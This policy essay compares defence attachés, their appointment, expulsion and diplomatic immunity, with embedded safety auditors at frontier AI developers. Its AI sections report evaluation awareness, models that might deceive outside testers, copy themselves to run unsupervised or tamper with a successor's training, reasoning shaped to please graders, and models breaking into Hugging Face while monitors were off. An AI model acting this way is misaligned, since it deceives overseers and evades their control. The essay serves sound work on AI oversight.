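# Defence attachés as a model for embedded safety auditors at frontier AI developers

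## What are defence attachés and embedded AI auditors, and why compare them?

A defence attaché is a serving military officer whom one country posts to its embassy in another. The officer works as a diplomat, represents their own country's armed forces and reports on the host's, with the host government's knowledge and consent. An embedded AI auditor is an independent outsider who checks an advanced AI developer's safety claims and practices while working inside the company. Attachés work under a treaty and draw on generations of practice, whereas embedded auditors appeared in 2026, on terms that the companies largely set.

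### What a defence attaché does

Most of an attaché's work is open and fairly routine. According to the Bundeswehr's *Military attachés abroad*, German attachés report on the host country's defence policy, armed forces and arms industry. They write assessments, visit troops, attend conferences and explain German policy to local officials. The office is small, typically made up of the attaché, a chief clerk and an assistant for administration and languages. It may cover more than one country, as does the Moscow office described on the Swiss government's *Defence Attaché* page, which covers Russia, Armenia and Kazakhstan.

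Attachés learn much of what they know from people. The Swiss Armed Forces say in *Defence Attaché Operations* (2025) that the post's value lies in a network of contacts that reaches directly into defence ministries and general staffs. Foreign officers share information with someone they trust, and according to the Swiss, that trust comes only from permanent contact. Switzerland also has agreements with many states to protect military information, which makes partners more willing to share even confidential material.

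Everyone involved understands that a defence attaché is not neutral. Attachés answer to people at home, usually in both the defence and foreign ministries. The German defence ministry seconds its attachés to the foreign office. Simon Diggins, British attaché in Kabul from 2008 to 2010, told Forces News in *What is the role of a defence attaché?* that the job sits between the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office. The Danish Ministry of Defence, in *Defence attachés and military advisers*, calls its attachés its "eyes and ears".

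The sending state posts a diplomat to the receiving state, which hosts them. The main treaty on diplomatic relations is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), in force since 1964. Under Article 2, states set up permanent missions by mutual consent. Article 3 lists the functions of a mission, including finding out "by all lawful means" about conditions in the receiving state and reporting home, so gathering information about the host is a recognised part of a diplomat's job.

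Consent also matters in the rest of the system. The receiving state may insist on approving an attaché's name beforehand and may later send the attaché home without giving a reason, but it may not arrest or prosecute the attaché during the posting. According to the Convention's preamble, the purpose of such treatment is "not to benefit individuals but to ensure the efficient performance" of a mission's work. Anyone who wants special protection for AI auditors would likewise need to argue that their work requires it.

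Article 26 of the Convention guarantees diplomats freedom to travel, except in zones that the receiving state closes for national security. The Convention gives attachés no right to enter arsenals or read the host's files, including its war plans. They have to rely on what the host shows them, what contacts tell them and what they can lawfully observe.

### How outsiders have tested AI models

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

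These companies test their own models and also invite outsiders to test them. Until recently the outsiders mostly worked remotely. The developer gave them access to a checkpoint, a saved version of a model, through an API, a remote interface that takes in prompts and returns the model's answers. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was often the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers gave access to anything non-public, they did so through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely saw, and they could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what was published. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, describes the evaluators' position as "limited, precarious and often remote".

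Remote testing can show a lot about what a model can do when prompted, but it is much weaker at detecting risks outside the finished model.

Some safety problems arise in training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of deception. This check works only if training has not taught the model to write reasoning that pleases a grader. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that a configuration error had let the written reasoning influence the reward in 8% of training episodes. An evaluator with only API access could read the model's reasoning without discovering this error, which outsiders know about because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

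Other risks come from how developers use their models before anyone outside the company sees them. Companies use new models as agents that carry out long coding and research tasks with little supervision. These agents may run with fewer safeguards than the public product, and some can start training runs or access the company's production code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm done during this earlier use. Apollo Research gives two examples: a model might set up copies of itself to run unsupervised inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor.

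Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's procedures, which are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. An accurate coverage figure can still leave out important traffic, so someone has to examine what the monitoring missed.

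Tests can also mislead, because models increasingly distinguish them from real use and behave differently, often more safely, when they detect one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research warns that a model with both evaluation awareness and a capacity for deception could look harmless to every outside tester but act harmfully after release. It recommends giving evaluators deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

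Charnock and colleagues doubt that developers could simply send evaluators more material remotely instead of hosting them on site. A developer could build a copy of its internal set-up for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time. Remote access to sensitive systems also means passing credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them might reach the model weights. That risk gives the developer its own reason to prefer evaluators who work on site.

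### What an embedded assessment is

Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. "Employee-like" means comparable to the access the developer's own staff have when they do similar safety work. The evaluators can query internal models, interview the engineers who run the monitoring, sit in on meetings and read incident reports.

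The idea of embedded AI auditors moved quickly from think-tank papers to public promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators desks, badges and a right to publish key findings without editorial control by the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. OpenAI's first agreements are more modest. One lets six people from Apollo Research work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

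A periodic auditor, by contrast, arrives with an agreed scope, checks a set of claims against a standard, writes a report and leaves until the next audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the way people use it keep changing. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They accept repeated visits only as a stopgap.

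An auditor working inside a company can also come across decisions that an auditor with a fixed list of claims to check might never hear about. In *Send Them In*, Leicht imagines a few outsiders who are in OpenAI's internal chat, eat in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask executives for a conversation. He argues that many of the worst risks start with decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test, so auditors should watch the company that makes those decisions.

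The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. At present, embedded assessments are distinguished by their depth of access, while long-term presence is still mostly an aspiration. One of the first two lasted three weeks and the other six days. Charnock and colleagues allow that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, with the access of a remote employee. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would combine periodic reviews with continuous monitoring.

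### What the two roles have in common

If that aspiration is met, the auditor's position will be much like the attaché's. Both live or work on the host's ground and depend on the people around them for much of what they learn. In his essay, Leicht makes a point close to the Swiss remark about trust and permanent contact. He argues that outside evaluators already get on with the safety teams at the leading developers, whereas if officials from the National Security Agency joined an internal chat channel, people would stop talking in it. He also concedes that familiarity raises the risk of capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the outlook of the organisation it oversees.

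The host would rather keep some information private, often for legitimate reasons. States have war plans, and developers have training methods that competitors would pay for. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators will overhear conversations, notice systems outside their remit, or learn things from employees that those employees have not told their managers. Developers would treat these as leaks to contain, but attachés routinely gather information in these ways.

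An attaché is posted to a country to send what they learn home, whereas an auditor can keep the host's secrets. Apollo Research has proposed that an independent reviewer could examine the sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion, giving the public a credible verdict without revealing those details to competitors. This should make an auditor easier for a host to tolerate than an attaché, provided the host trusts the auditor to keep the details confidential.

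Attachés and auditors also both owe their loyalty to someone outside the organisation that hosts them. The attaché reports to a government, while the auditor answers to an evaluation organisation and, through published reports, to the public. But the attaché openly serves one side, and an auditor suspected of doing so would be of little use.

Finally, the host can punish an attaché or an auditor for doing the job well. A receiving state can expel an attaché who has seen too much, and a developer can end an auditor's contract, decline to renew it or go to court. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked developers to shield evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including through reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue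 after a critical report. The signatories cite no case in which a developer has retaliated, so the letter is evidence that they fear retaliation, but not yet that there is a pattern of it.

### Access, independence and legal protection

An embedded auditor has three needs that can organise the comparison with attachés. The conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter mostly fall under these needs, and Charnock and colleagues list all three among the terms a contract should settle in advance.

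- **Access** means being able to see and ask enough to reach a conclusion of one's own. The letter's signatories want it to match that of a developer's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. No attaché has ever been entitled to anything like this.
- **Independence** means that the auditor's findings and livelihood do not hang on the host's goodwill. The signatories would bar evaluation organisations that a frontier developer owns or governs, those with other significant business with one, and any payment that depends on the findings. An attaché gets independence almost for free, because the sending state makes the appointment and the officer keeps a commission in its forces.
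- **Legal protection** means that the host cannot use the courts to silence or ruin the auditor. Attachés have immunity from criminal prosecution in the receiving state and from most civil suits. Auditors have their contracts and the ordinary law.

Attachés thus have more independence and legal protection than auditors. Diplomatic practice may offer lessons on both, but much less on access, because developers have already promised auditors more access than any general staff would grant a foreign officer.

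Published proposals for embedded auditors are mainly modelled on inspectors rather than attachés. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing, along with the safeguards inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties to see how a future AI treaty might handle inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* comes closest to the attaché model. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier developers, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. A state would send these observers, as it sends attachés, but they would do an inspector's job of verifying agreed limits on AI development.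 The comparison with attachés is therefore less established in this debate than the inspection models, and still needs to be tested.

The comparison is worth testing for two reasons. First, an embedded auditor in 2026, like an attaché, needs the host's consent, whereas inspectors at nuclear plants and banks have legal authority and cannot be turned away. States have managed to build durable rules for attachés on the basis of consent. Second, the two roles require similar judgement. An arms inspector can often check whether a banned substance is present, but with AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, the question is whether a capability is dangerous. Answering it is close to an attaché's daily work of assessing what a host's forces could do.

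The most obvious objection to the comparison is that an evaluation organisation lacks a state's power to retaliate in kind if a developer revokes its staff's access. A state whose attaché is expelled can expel one of the other side's in return, and both governments know this before either acts.

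## How is a defence attaché appointed, and who can refuse or remove one?

A sending state chooses its defence attaché. The receiving state can refuse or remove that officer, but its only power over the choice of a replacement is to refuse again.

### Getting the host's approval

A defence attaché needs an embassy, which both states must agree to establish under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention. Some host states also require a separate agreement for the attaché's office. Latvia, for example, accepts military staff only after its government has consented to a defence attaché office inside the embassy, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

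The sending state then picks an officer. Under Article 7 of the United Nations treaty it "may freely appoint" its embassy staff, and for most of them the host only receives notice. Ambassadors always need the host's prior agreement. For military, naval and air attachés, each host decides whether to ask for names in advance. The treaty gives no reason for treating attachés differently, but a host presumably wants to vet a foreign officer who is coming to study its army.

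Britain, Latvia and Germany all ask for the names of proposed defence attachés. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) sets out its rules in *Military, Naval or Air Attachés*, and the German Federal Foreign Office sets out its rules in *Appointment of defence, army, naval and air attachés, defence research attachés* (2025).

| Receiving state | What the embassy submits | Whom the rule covers | Timing |
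|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Name, rank, job title and CV | The principal defence attaché and the attachés for each service, but no deputies or assistants | Before the appointment; the officer may not start work until Britain approves |
| Latvia | Name and a short biography | Attachés and their deputies | At least four weeks before arrival |
| Germany | Detailed CV in German or English, and a copy of the passport's data page | Attachés, their deputies and defence research attachés | "In good time" before arrival; attachés and deputies may not enter Germany until it tells them they are welcome |

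The three countries require little paperwork, and none asks for an interview or proof that the officer is good at the job. The host presumably checks the name with its own security services, but it only has to decide whether the person is acceptable. The sending state is responsible for judging competence. Britain doesn't review deputies and assistants in advance, though it can expel one later like any other diplomat.

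OpenAI also approves the individual auditors who work in its offices. A receiving state has a similar power under Article 7, but it can only reject the sending state's candidates, not propose its own. If it turns down one colonel, the sending state also chooses the next candidate. Refusing everyone would leave the post empty without getting the host a friendlier attaché.

Article 8 also gives the host state some control over appointments. Diplomats should in principle be nationals of the sending state, which may appoint a citizen of the host state only with the host's consent, and the host may withdraw that consent at any time. A sending state may also assign one attaché to several countries, as Switzerland does with its attaché in Moscow, but Article 5 requires it to notify all of them, and any of them can object. AI developers might want the same right to object to an auditor who also works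 at a competitor.

Once the host has approved the officer, the remaining steps are mostly administrative. Under Article 10 the embassy notifies the foreign ministry of the officer's appointment, arrival and final departure, and does the same for family members and any private servants. Latvia holds no accreditation ceremony. The new attaché gets an identity card and pays a first courtesy visit to the defence ministry's director of defence policy, who may be the attaché's most useful contact.

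If the two states have not agreed on the size of the embassy, Article 11 also lets the host limit it to what the host considers "reasonable and normal", given local conditions and the embassy's needs. Within similar bounds, the host may refuse a whole category of officials, provided it does not discriminate between countries. It could in principle refuse naval attachés from every country, but refusing them from only one would normally breach the rule.

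### Whose officer the attaché remains

An officer posted abroad keeps their commission, which is their appointment in their own state's armed forces. Officials at home still pay the officer, assess their work and decide their next job. The United States has published its rules for this in some detail.

American attachés belong to the Defense Attaché Service, run by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The most senior one in each embassy is the "senior defense official/defense attaché". *DoD Operations at U.S. Embassies* (2013), a Department of Defense directive, sets the rules for that post. It is still on the department's current list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, which uses the department's new name, the Department of War.

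In the United States, the army, navy, air force, marines or coast guard nominates an officer. The DIA manages selection and training jointly with the agency responsible for military cooperation with other countries. The American commander for the region and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must concur, two under secretaries recommend the officer, and the secretary of defense signs the letter of appointment. The officer must also finish the training and arrive in the country before taking up the title. The host country must approve the officer as well.

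The officer's own service pays their salary, allowances and moving costs, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Attache Service (DAS)* (2009), an instruction released in redacted form. The DIA funds the attaché service's other running costs, with some exceptions. Under the 2013 directive, the director of the DIA and the regional commander review the officer's performance, which affects their prospects of promotion. Neither may delegate the review below their own deputy. Because the host government neither pays nor rates attachés, an officer who sends home an unwelcome report on its army has no reason to fear for their salary.

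The attaché also answers to the ambassador. The U.S. Code's *Chief of mission* (2023) gives an ambassador "full responsibility for the direction, coordination, and supervision" of executive branch employees in the country. There are exceptions, and the directive leaves out military personnel under a regional commander's command, but attachés are not in that group. The attaché advises the ambassador on defence and follows the ambassador's guidance on diplomatic work. The Pentagon cannot enlarge or shrink the attaché's office without the ambassador's approval. However, the directive gives the ambassador no part in the attaché's performance reviews.

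This splits authority, which could cause friction, but it also means that no single superior controls everything. The attaché's own authority is modest. The senior attaché coordinates most of the other Defense Department staff at the embassy but cannot punish them under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces.

The services vet attachés carefully. Under the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Attaché Program* (2019), screening usually starts two to three years before the officer is due in the host country. Candidates may not hold a second citizenship or have family, commercial or other ties to the host country that could interfere with the work, and they must pass a counterintelligence polygraph test. They then attend attaché school and often take a language course as well.

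Air Force attachés may extend a tour, but not beyond four years in the country, and they rarely go straight from one attaché post to another. The instruction does not describe these limits as a guard against capture, and career planning may explain them just as well. Still, an officer who knows that the next job is back home has less reason to please the host. But every few years a new attaché has to rebuild contacts. To avoid gaps, the Air Force expects attachés to serve their full tours, and it and the DIA will cut one short only for a good reason.

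An attaché's ties to home are part of what the host gains from the arrangement. In an open letter that Defense One (2022) published after the Pentagon downgraded five attaché posts held by generals, a colonel who had served twice as an attaché told the defense secretary that host nations don't care about rank and want someone who is well informed and has influence in Washington. This is one officer's view, and a colonel has some reason to play down rank, but it suggests a parallel. A developer that hopes an auditor will reassure the public needs one whom people outside the company listen to.

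Article 42 of the Convention bars a diplomat from practising any professional or commercial activity for personal profit in the receiving state. An attaché therefore cannot do paid consulting for a local arms manufacturer. The ban applies only during the posting, and the Convention contains no cooling-off period, so any limit on a retired attaché joining that manufacturer later has to come from the sending state's own law.

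### What an attaché may find out

Article 3 does not list the "lawful means" by which a mission may learn about its host. Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws, so in practice those laws largely determine which means are lawful. A state with broad secrecy laws can make much routine information-gathering unlawful without any change to the treaty. An attaché who breaks such a law is immune from prosecution, but the host can always expel them.

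The US Air Force describes the job of American attachés as to "openly observe and report". Their reports are meant to give the ambassador an objective view of the host air force's capabilities, limits and intentions. An attaché might count the aircraft at a public air show, ask a host officer over dinner why half of them did not fly, and report both the count and the officer's answer.

The host also controls the official channels. Article 41 requires all official business to go through the foreign ministry or another ministry that the two sides agree on. In Washington, the 2009 instruction requires the DIA to run a central contact point for foreign attachés accredited to deal with the defence secretary's office, the Joint Staff and the defence agencies. Each military department runs its own contact point. This arrangement is convenient for attachés and helps US officials track who is asking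 about what.

The host also has wide control over travel, because Article 26 sets no maximum size for the security zones that it may close to diplomats. Under Article 47, states must not discriminate between one another in applying the Convention, but a host may apply a provision restrictively to a country that applies it restrictively to the host's own embassy. If one government closes half its territory to a neighbour's diplomats, the neighbour can do the same in return without breaching the treaty.

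Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations also forbids diplomats to interfere in the host's internal affairs. An attaché may report home that a general is incompetent, but should not campaign to have the general replaced. An auditor's job is different, because auditors are placed inside an AI developer partly so that it will change course when they find something wrong. An auditor who urged the company to stop a training run would be interfering in a way that Article 41 forbids to diplomats.

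Attachés differ from spies partly in their openness. An intelligence agency openly runs the American attaché system. Britain's former attaché in Moscow writes in *Britain’s diplomacy with Russia needs a rethink* (The Spectator, 2024) that every Russian defence attaché comes from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If he is right, a host that objects to intelligence officers as such would have to refuse all Russian attachés. A host can more consistently object to officers who conceal their intelligence connection or use unlawful methods.

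### Sending an attaché home

Under Article 9, the receiving state may declare a diplomat persona non grata "at any time and without having to explain its decision", even before the person arrives. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end their role at the embassy. If it refuses, or fails to act within a "reasonable period", the receiving state may stop recognising the person as a member of the mission, which ends the diplomat's function under Article 43.

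The treaty does not define a "reasonable period", and recent deadlines have varied. Russia gave a British embassy official two weeks in January 2026 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russian Foreign Ministry expels British diplomat accused of spying by the FSB*, 2026) and two Italian diplomats three days in July (Xinhua, *Russia declares 2 Italian diplomats persona non grata*, 2026).

The host doesn't have to present evidence, and the Convention gives the diplomat no hearing or appeal. Expulsion is about the strongest measure a host can take, since it cannot arrest the diplomat or put them on trial. An expelled attaché loses a posting, a home and a set of contacts, but returns to the same armed forces with the same rank and salary. The sending state may propose a successor, because expulsion under Article 9 does not abolish the post.

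### How Britain and Russia lost their attachés in 2024

The prospect of losing its own attaché in return does not always hold a government back, as Britain and Russia showed in May 2024.

On 8 May 2024 James Cleverly, then Britain's home secretary, told the House of Commons that Britain would expel the Russian defence attaché, whom he called "an undeclared military intelligence officer" (Parallel Parliament, *Russia Debate*, 2024). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) identified the attaché as Colonel Maxim Elovik. Prosecutors had recently charged five people in an investigation into a suspected arson attack on a Ukraine-linked business in London, and Cleverly described a wider pattern of Russian sabotage and espionage across Europe. He did not link Elovik personally to the fire. Britain also removed diplomatic status from several Russian-owned properties, including the embassy's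 trade and defence section in Highgate, and limited how long Russian diplomats could stay in the country.

Eight days later, on 16 May, Russia's foreign ministry declared the British defence attaché, Royal Navy captain Adrian Coghill, persona non grata and gave him a week to leave, according to Interfax's *Russia declares UK military attache in Moscow persona non grata* (2024). By its own account, the ministry was responding to Britain's decision of 8 May to expel Elovik. Grant Shapps, the British defence secretary, called Coghill's expulsion a "desperate move", according to Heren (2024), in *Russia expels British diplomat, after UK orders Moscow's military attache to leave*.

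Cleverly had tried to limit the dispute. In the same day's debate, he called the British measures "calibrated" and said that Britain would protect its lines of communication with Russia (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Coghill's predecessor, writing in the Spectator, thought the government had just cut the most useful one. The expulsions ended a permanent British military presence in Moscow that dated from 1941. The ambassador would now have to handle military contacts without a military adviser in the country, which the former attaché considered a poor substitute for direct links between the two defence ministries.

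His article is also the best evidence here that reciprocity restrains governments, since decisions not to expel an attaché seldom make the news. He writes that the Home Office had lobbied for the Russian attaché's removal since 2018 and that Ben Wallace, defence secretary before Shapps, blocked it. He adds that throughout the Cold War, British governments judged it better to keep military ties than to cut them after each Russian provocation. He had held the Moscow post himself and plainly thought it should continue, so he is not a neutral witness. But his account is specific, and it makes sense that the Ministry of Defence objected, because it stood to lose its own officer in Moscow.

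The dispute continued after Russia's reply, and that September Russia announced that it was expelling six more British diplomats, whom it accused of spying. Britain said that Russia had acted some weeks earlier and linked the expulsions to British measures in May, according to ABC News' *Russia expels 6 British diplomats it accuses of spying*. Governments like to present each step as restoring the balance, but each side can regard the other's last move as the one that upset it. When Britain revoked a Russian diplomat's accreditation in another exchange, it called this "reciprocal action" in the FCDO's *Statement* and warned that it would treat anything further from Russia as an escalation.

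Later cases follow much the same pattern. Italy told two Russian service attachés to leave in 2026, and Russia responded in July by expelling two Italians. Only one of them, an assistant defence attaché, held a similar post, and the other was an embassy official.

On 20 November Denmark gave the Russian defence attaché, Vladimir Grekov, seven days to leave, after its security service concluded that Russian intelligence was behind a foiled plot to kill a Ukrainian-American rapper in Denmark. Russia denies this. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, stressed that Denmark did not mean to break off diplomatic relations altogether, and Russia promised a fitting reply, according to B.T.'s *Talsperson* (2026). On 1 December Russia gave the Danish attaché, Lars Hjulgaard, a week to leave, which *Rusland udviser Danmarks forsvarsattaché* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) describes as a direct response.

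Løkke Rasmussen said Russia's reply did not surprise him, so Denmark had presumably accepted in advance that sending a signal would mean losing Hjulgaard. The loss mattered because, he said, Denmark now had only a "very, very small" diplomatic presence left in Russia (B.T., *Løkke er ikke overrasket over Ruslands udvisning af forsvarsattaché*, 2026).

In these cases the threat of retaliation protected attachés only while their governments valued the relationship more than the gesture of an expulsion. It also did not protect individual officers once a dispute had begun, and Coghill and Hjulgaard had to leave over disputes that others had started.

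## What does diplomatic immunity protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Britain and Russia could expel each other's attachés in 2024, but neither could have arrested them or put them on trial. People usually call this protection "diplomatic immunity", but the United Nations' Vienna Convention distinguishes two kinds. Inviolability stops the host's police and other officials from arresting a person, searching a place or seizing a document. Immunity from jurisdiction stops the host's courts from trying a diplomat or hearing most lawsuits against one. A defence attaché has both, each with its own limits.

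Diplomatic immunity does not put an attaché above the host's laws. In *Diplomatic and Consular Immunity*, its guide for police, the U.S. Department of State warns officers not to mistake immunity for a pardon. Immunity keeps a court from acting, but if it ends, the court may be able to try the diplomat for something they did while immune.

### Arrests, searches and seizures

Article 29 forbids the host to arrest or detain a diplomat in any way, and requires it to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent attacks by others. Attachés count as diplomats for this purpose. In the United States, anyone with the title of attaché or assistant attaché qualifies once the State Department has accepted them, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025), a draft chapter of a restatement of American foreign relations law.

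Police may not handcuff a diplomat, and Article 30 extends this protection to the diplomat's home, papers, correspondence and most other property. American lawyers count a hotel room as a home and a car as property, so police may not search an attaché's hotel room or car.

Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars the host's officials from entering an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. Even a court order doesn't override this, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), which became the basis of the treaty. But the embassy is still on the host's territory. *Diplomatic Immunity and Diplomatic Premises*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, treats embassies in Britain as British territory where English criminal law applies.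 Prosecutors could charge the terrorists who seized the Iranian embassy in London in 1980 under that law because the terrorists had no immunity of their own.

For an officer whose job is to report home, the protection of documents and messages matters about as much as freedom from arrest. Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "wherever they may be". The commission that drafted it refused requests to narrow this protection, and gave papers carried by a member of the mission as an example of what it covers.

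Article 27 protects an embassy's communications with its government. The embassy may send messages in code and use couriers, whom the host may not arrest, but it needs the host's consent to install a radio transmitter. The host may not open or hold up the diplomatic bag, the marked packages in which an embassy sends official documents and equipment. However, customs officers may inspect an attaché's own suitcase in the attaché's presence if they have serious grounds to suspect it contains banned goods.

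Together, these rules let an attaché write a report that the host cannot lawfully read and send it through a channel it cannot lawfully block. An auditor who writes up findings on the host developer's computers has no such channel.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Under Article 31, the host state cannot prosecute a serving diplomat for a crime, however serious, unless the sending state agrees. Diplomats also do not have to testify, even when they are the victims.

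They are also immune from civil lawsuits and from administrative proceedings, such as those of a regulator, with three exceptions:

- a dispute over the ownership or possession of private real estate in the host country, unless the diplomat holds it for the mission;
- an inheritance case in which the diplomat is involved as a private person, for example as an heir or executor;
- a case about professional or commercial activity outside the diplomat's official functions.

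American courts read these exceptions narrowly. One held that a claim for damages over a broken lease did not fall under the real estate exception, which only concerns who owns the property, who may possess it and whether it must be sold.

The commercial exception has caused more argument, because diplomats employ people. In the UK Supreme Court's *Basfar v Wong* (2022), Josephine Wong, a domestic worker from the Philippines, sued a Saudi diplomat, Khalid Basfar, for unpaid wages. She alleged that his family confined her to the house, made her work from 7am to about 11.30pm without days off, and paid her only about £1,800 in almost two years. Basfar admitted none of this, but the judges assumed it was true to decide whether immunity would block the claim anyway.

 

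The family had brought Wong from Saudi Arabia to Britain in August 2016, and she escaped from the house in May 2018. The court held by three votes to two that Basfar would have no immunity from her claim if she proved the facts she alleged. All five judges agreed that hiring a cleaner or nanny is not ordinarily a commercial activity, according to the court's press summary, *Basfar (Respondent) v Wong (Appellant)* (2022). Like shopping, it is part of a diplomat's daily life. The majority thought forced labour was different because a worker enters employment freely, whereas Basfar had allegedly coerced Wong and profited substantially from her unpaid work.

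The two dissenting judges argued that bad conditions cannot turn employment into commerce. They feared that the exception's limits would be unclear and that British diplomats abroad would face retaliation. The majority saw no evidence of a risk of retaliation, and it used established legal concepts such as servitude and human trafficking to define the limits, which makes the ruling less open-ended than the dissenters feared. The ruling also does not affect immunity from prosecution. In a comment on the case, Sophie Ryan says this is the first time a senior court anywhere has interpreted the exception this way.

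### Why host states accept these limits

Lawyers have justified diplomatic protection in two main ways. The older theory, representation, is that a diplomat stands in for a sovereign state, over which the host has no authority. The other, functional necessity, is that diplomats could not do their work if the host could arrest, search or sue them at will. The International Law Commission noted in 1958 that functional necessity was gaining acceptance. It relied on that theory where state practice gave no clear answer, while keeping representation in mind. The Convention's preamble also mostly reflects functional necessity. It stresses the efficient work of missions, and only the words "as representing States" refer to representation.

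The functional necessity argument holds that diplomats need immunity to do their work. The usual reason for extending that immunity to acts outside their work, such as a drunken assault, is that a hostile host could invent the accusation. *Diplomatic Immunities Ratione Materiae under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Shi, 2018) argues that full immunity keeps people in important posts free from harassment. If only official acts were protected, the host's own judges would decide which acts were official, and an attaché who had filed an awkward report might face a drink-driving charge the following week. Full immunity also shields diplomats from genuine complaints. Of the two justifications for immunity, only functional necessity could apply to an AI auditor, who represents no sovereign.

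In return for granting immunity, the host gets an unrestricted power to expel diplomats. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, explained this exchange after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure. Iran did not appear in court, but its foreign minister wrote that the case was marginal compared with 25 years of American interference in his country.

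The ICJ (1980) found that Iran had offered no proof of espionage, and that even proof would not have justified holding the embassy staff. A host that suspects a diplomat of spying can declare them persona non grata. It need not give a reason, and the judges saw good grounds for this, because spying is hard to prove and can be hard to distinguish from lawful information-gathering. If the whole embassy is the problem, the host can break off relations and close it. The court called these rules a "self-contained régime", in which the treaty supplies the remedies for abuse. Trying the hostages, as Iranian officials had threatened, would have been a grave breach of Article 31.

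The judges considered the host's remedies "entirely efficacious", because an expelled diplomat who refuses to leave soon loses immunity. Expulsion can remove a person, but it cannot recover what the person has already reported. The diplomat's protection also depends on the host obeying the law, and Iran had already ignored the court's order of December 1979 to return the embassy.

A receiving state thus gives up punishment and keeps removal, whereas an AI developer currently has both.

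### Where the protection runs out

Immunity belongs to the sending state, so under Article 32 only the state can waive it, not the attaché. The waiver must be express, and a state that allows a lawsuit to go ahead must give a separate waiver before anyone can enforce the judgment. A diplomat who sues someone cannot claim immunity from a directly connected counterclaim.

Governments sometimes waive immunity under pressure. Shi describes how Zaire's ambassador to France, Ramazani Baya, killed two teenagers in November 1996 while driving at more than three times the speed limit to a meeting with his president. French police released him after confirming his status. Zaire recalled him but at first refused to waive his immunity, saying that a waiver would set "a bad precedent". It agreed after France pressured the president, who was in France for medical treatment. Baya returned to stand trial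 and received a two-year suspended sentence and a $10,000 fine.

The State Department asks for a waiver whenever a prosecutor would otherwise bring charges. If the sending state refuses a waiver for a felony or violent crime, the department requires the diplomat to leave and asks the police to obtain an arrest warrant in case the diplomat returns. Under Article 31(4), the sending state's own courts can also try the diplomat. A government may be willing to prosecute its attaché for a fatal crash, but it has little reason to do so for spying that it ordered.

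Articles 37 and 38 give different people at the embassy different levels of protection.

| Person | May the host arrest them? | May it prosecute them? | May someone sue them there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaché, and family members in the household who are not host nationals | No | No | Only under the three exceptions |
| Administrative and technical staff, such as an office manager | No | No | Yes, for acts outside their duties |
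| Service staff, such as a driver | Yes | Yes, for acts outside their duties | Yes, for acts outside their duties |
| Diplomat who is a national or permanent resident of the host state | Yes, except over official acts | Yes, except over official acts | Yes, except over official acts |
| Other staff who are nationals or permanent residents of the host state | Yes, unless the host grants more protection | Yes, unless the host grants more protection | Yes, unless the host grants more protection |

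An interpreter hired locally by the attaché's office may sit in on the same meetings as the attaché but have almost no protection. The Convention requires only that the host not exercise its power over such staff in a way that unduly interferes with the mission's work.

An attaché's protection shrinks when the posting ends. Full immunity, which covers private as well as official acts, lasts until the attaché leaves the country or has had a reasonable time to do so. Britain normally allows 31 days and the United States about 30. After that, Article 39 leaves only functional immunity, which covers acts the attaché performed as a member of the mission.

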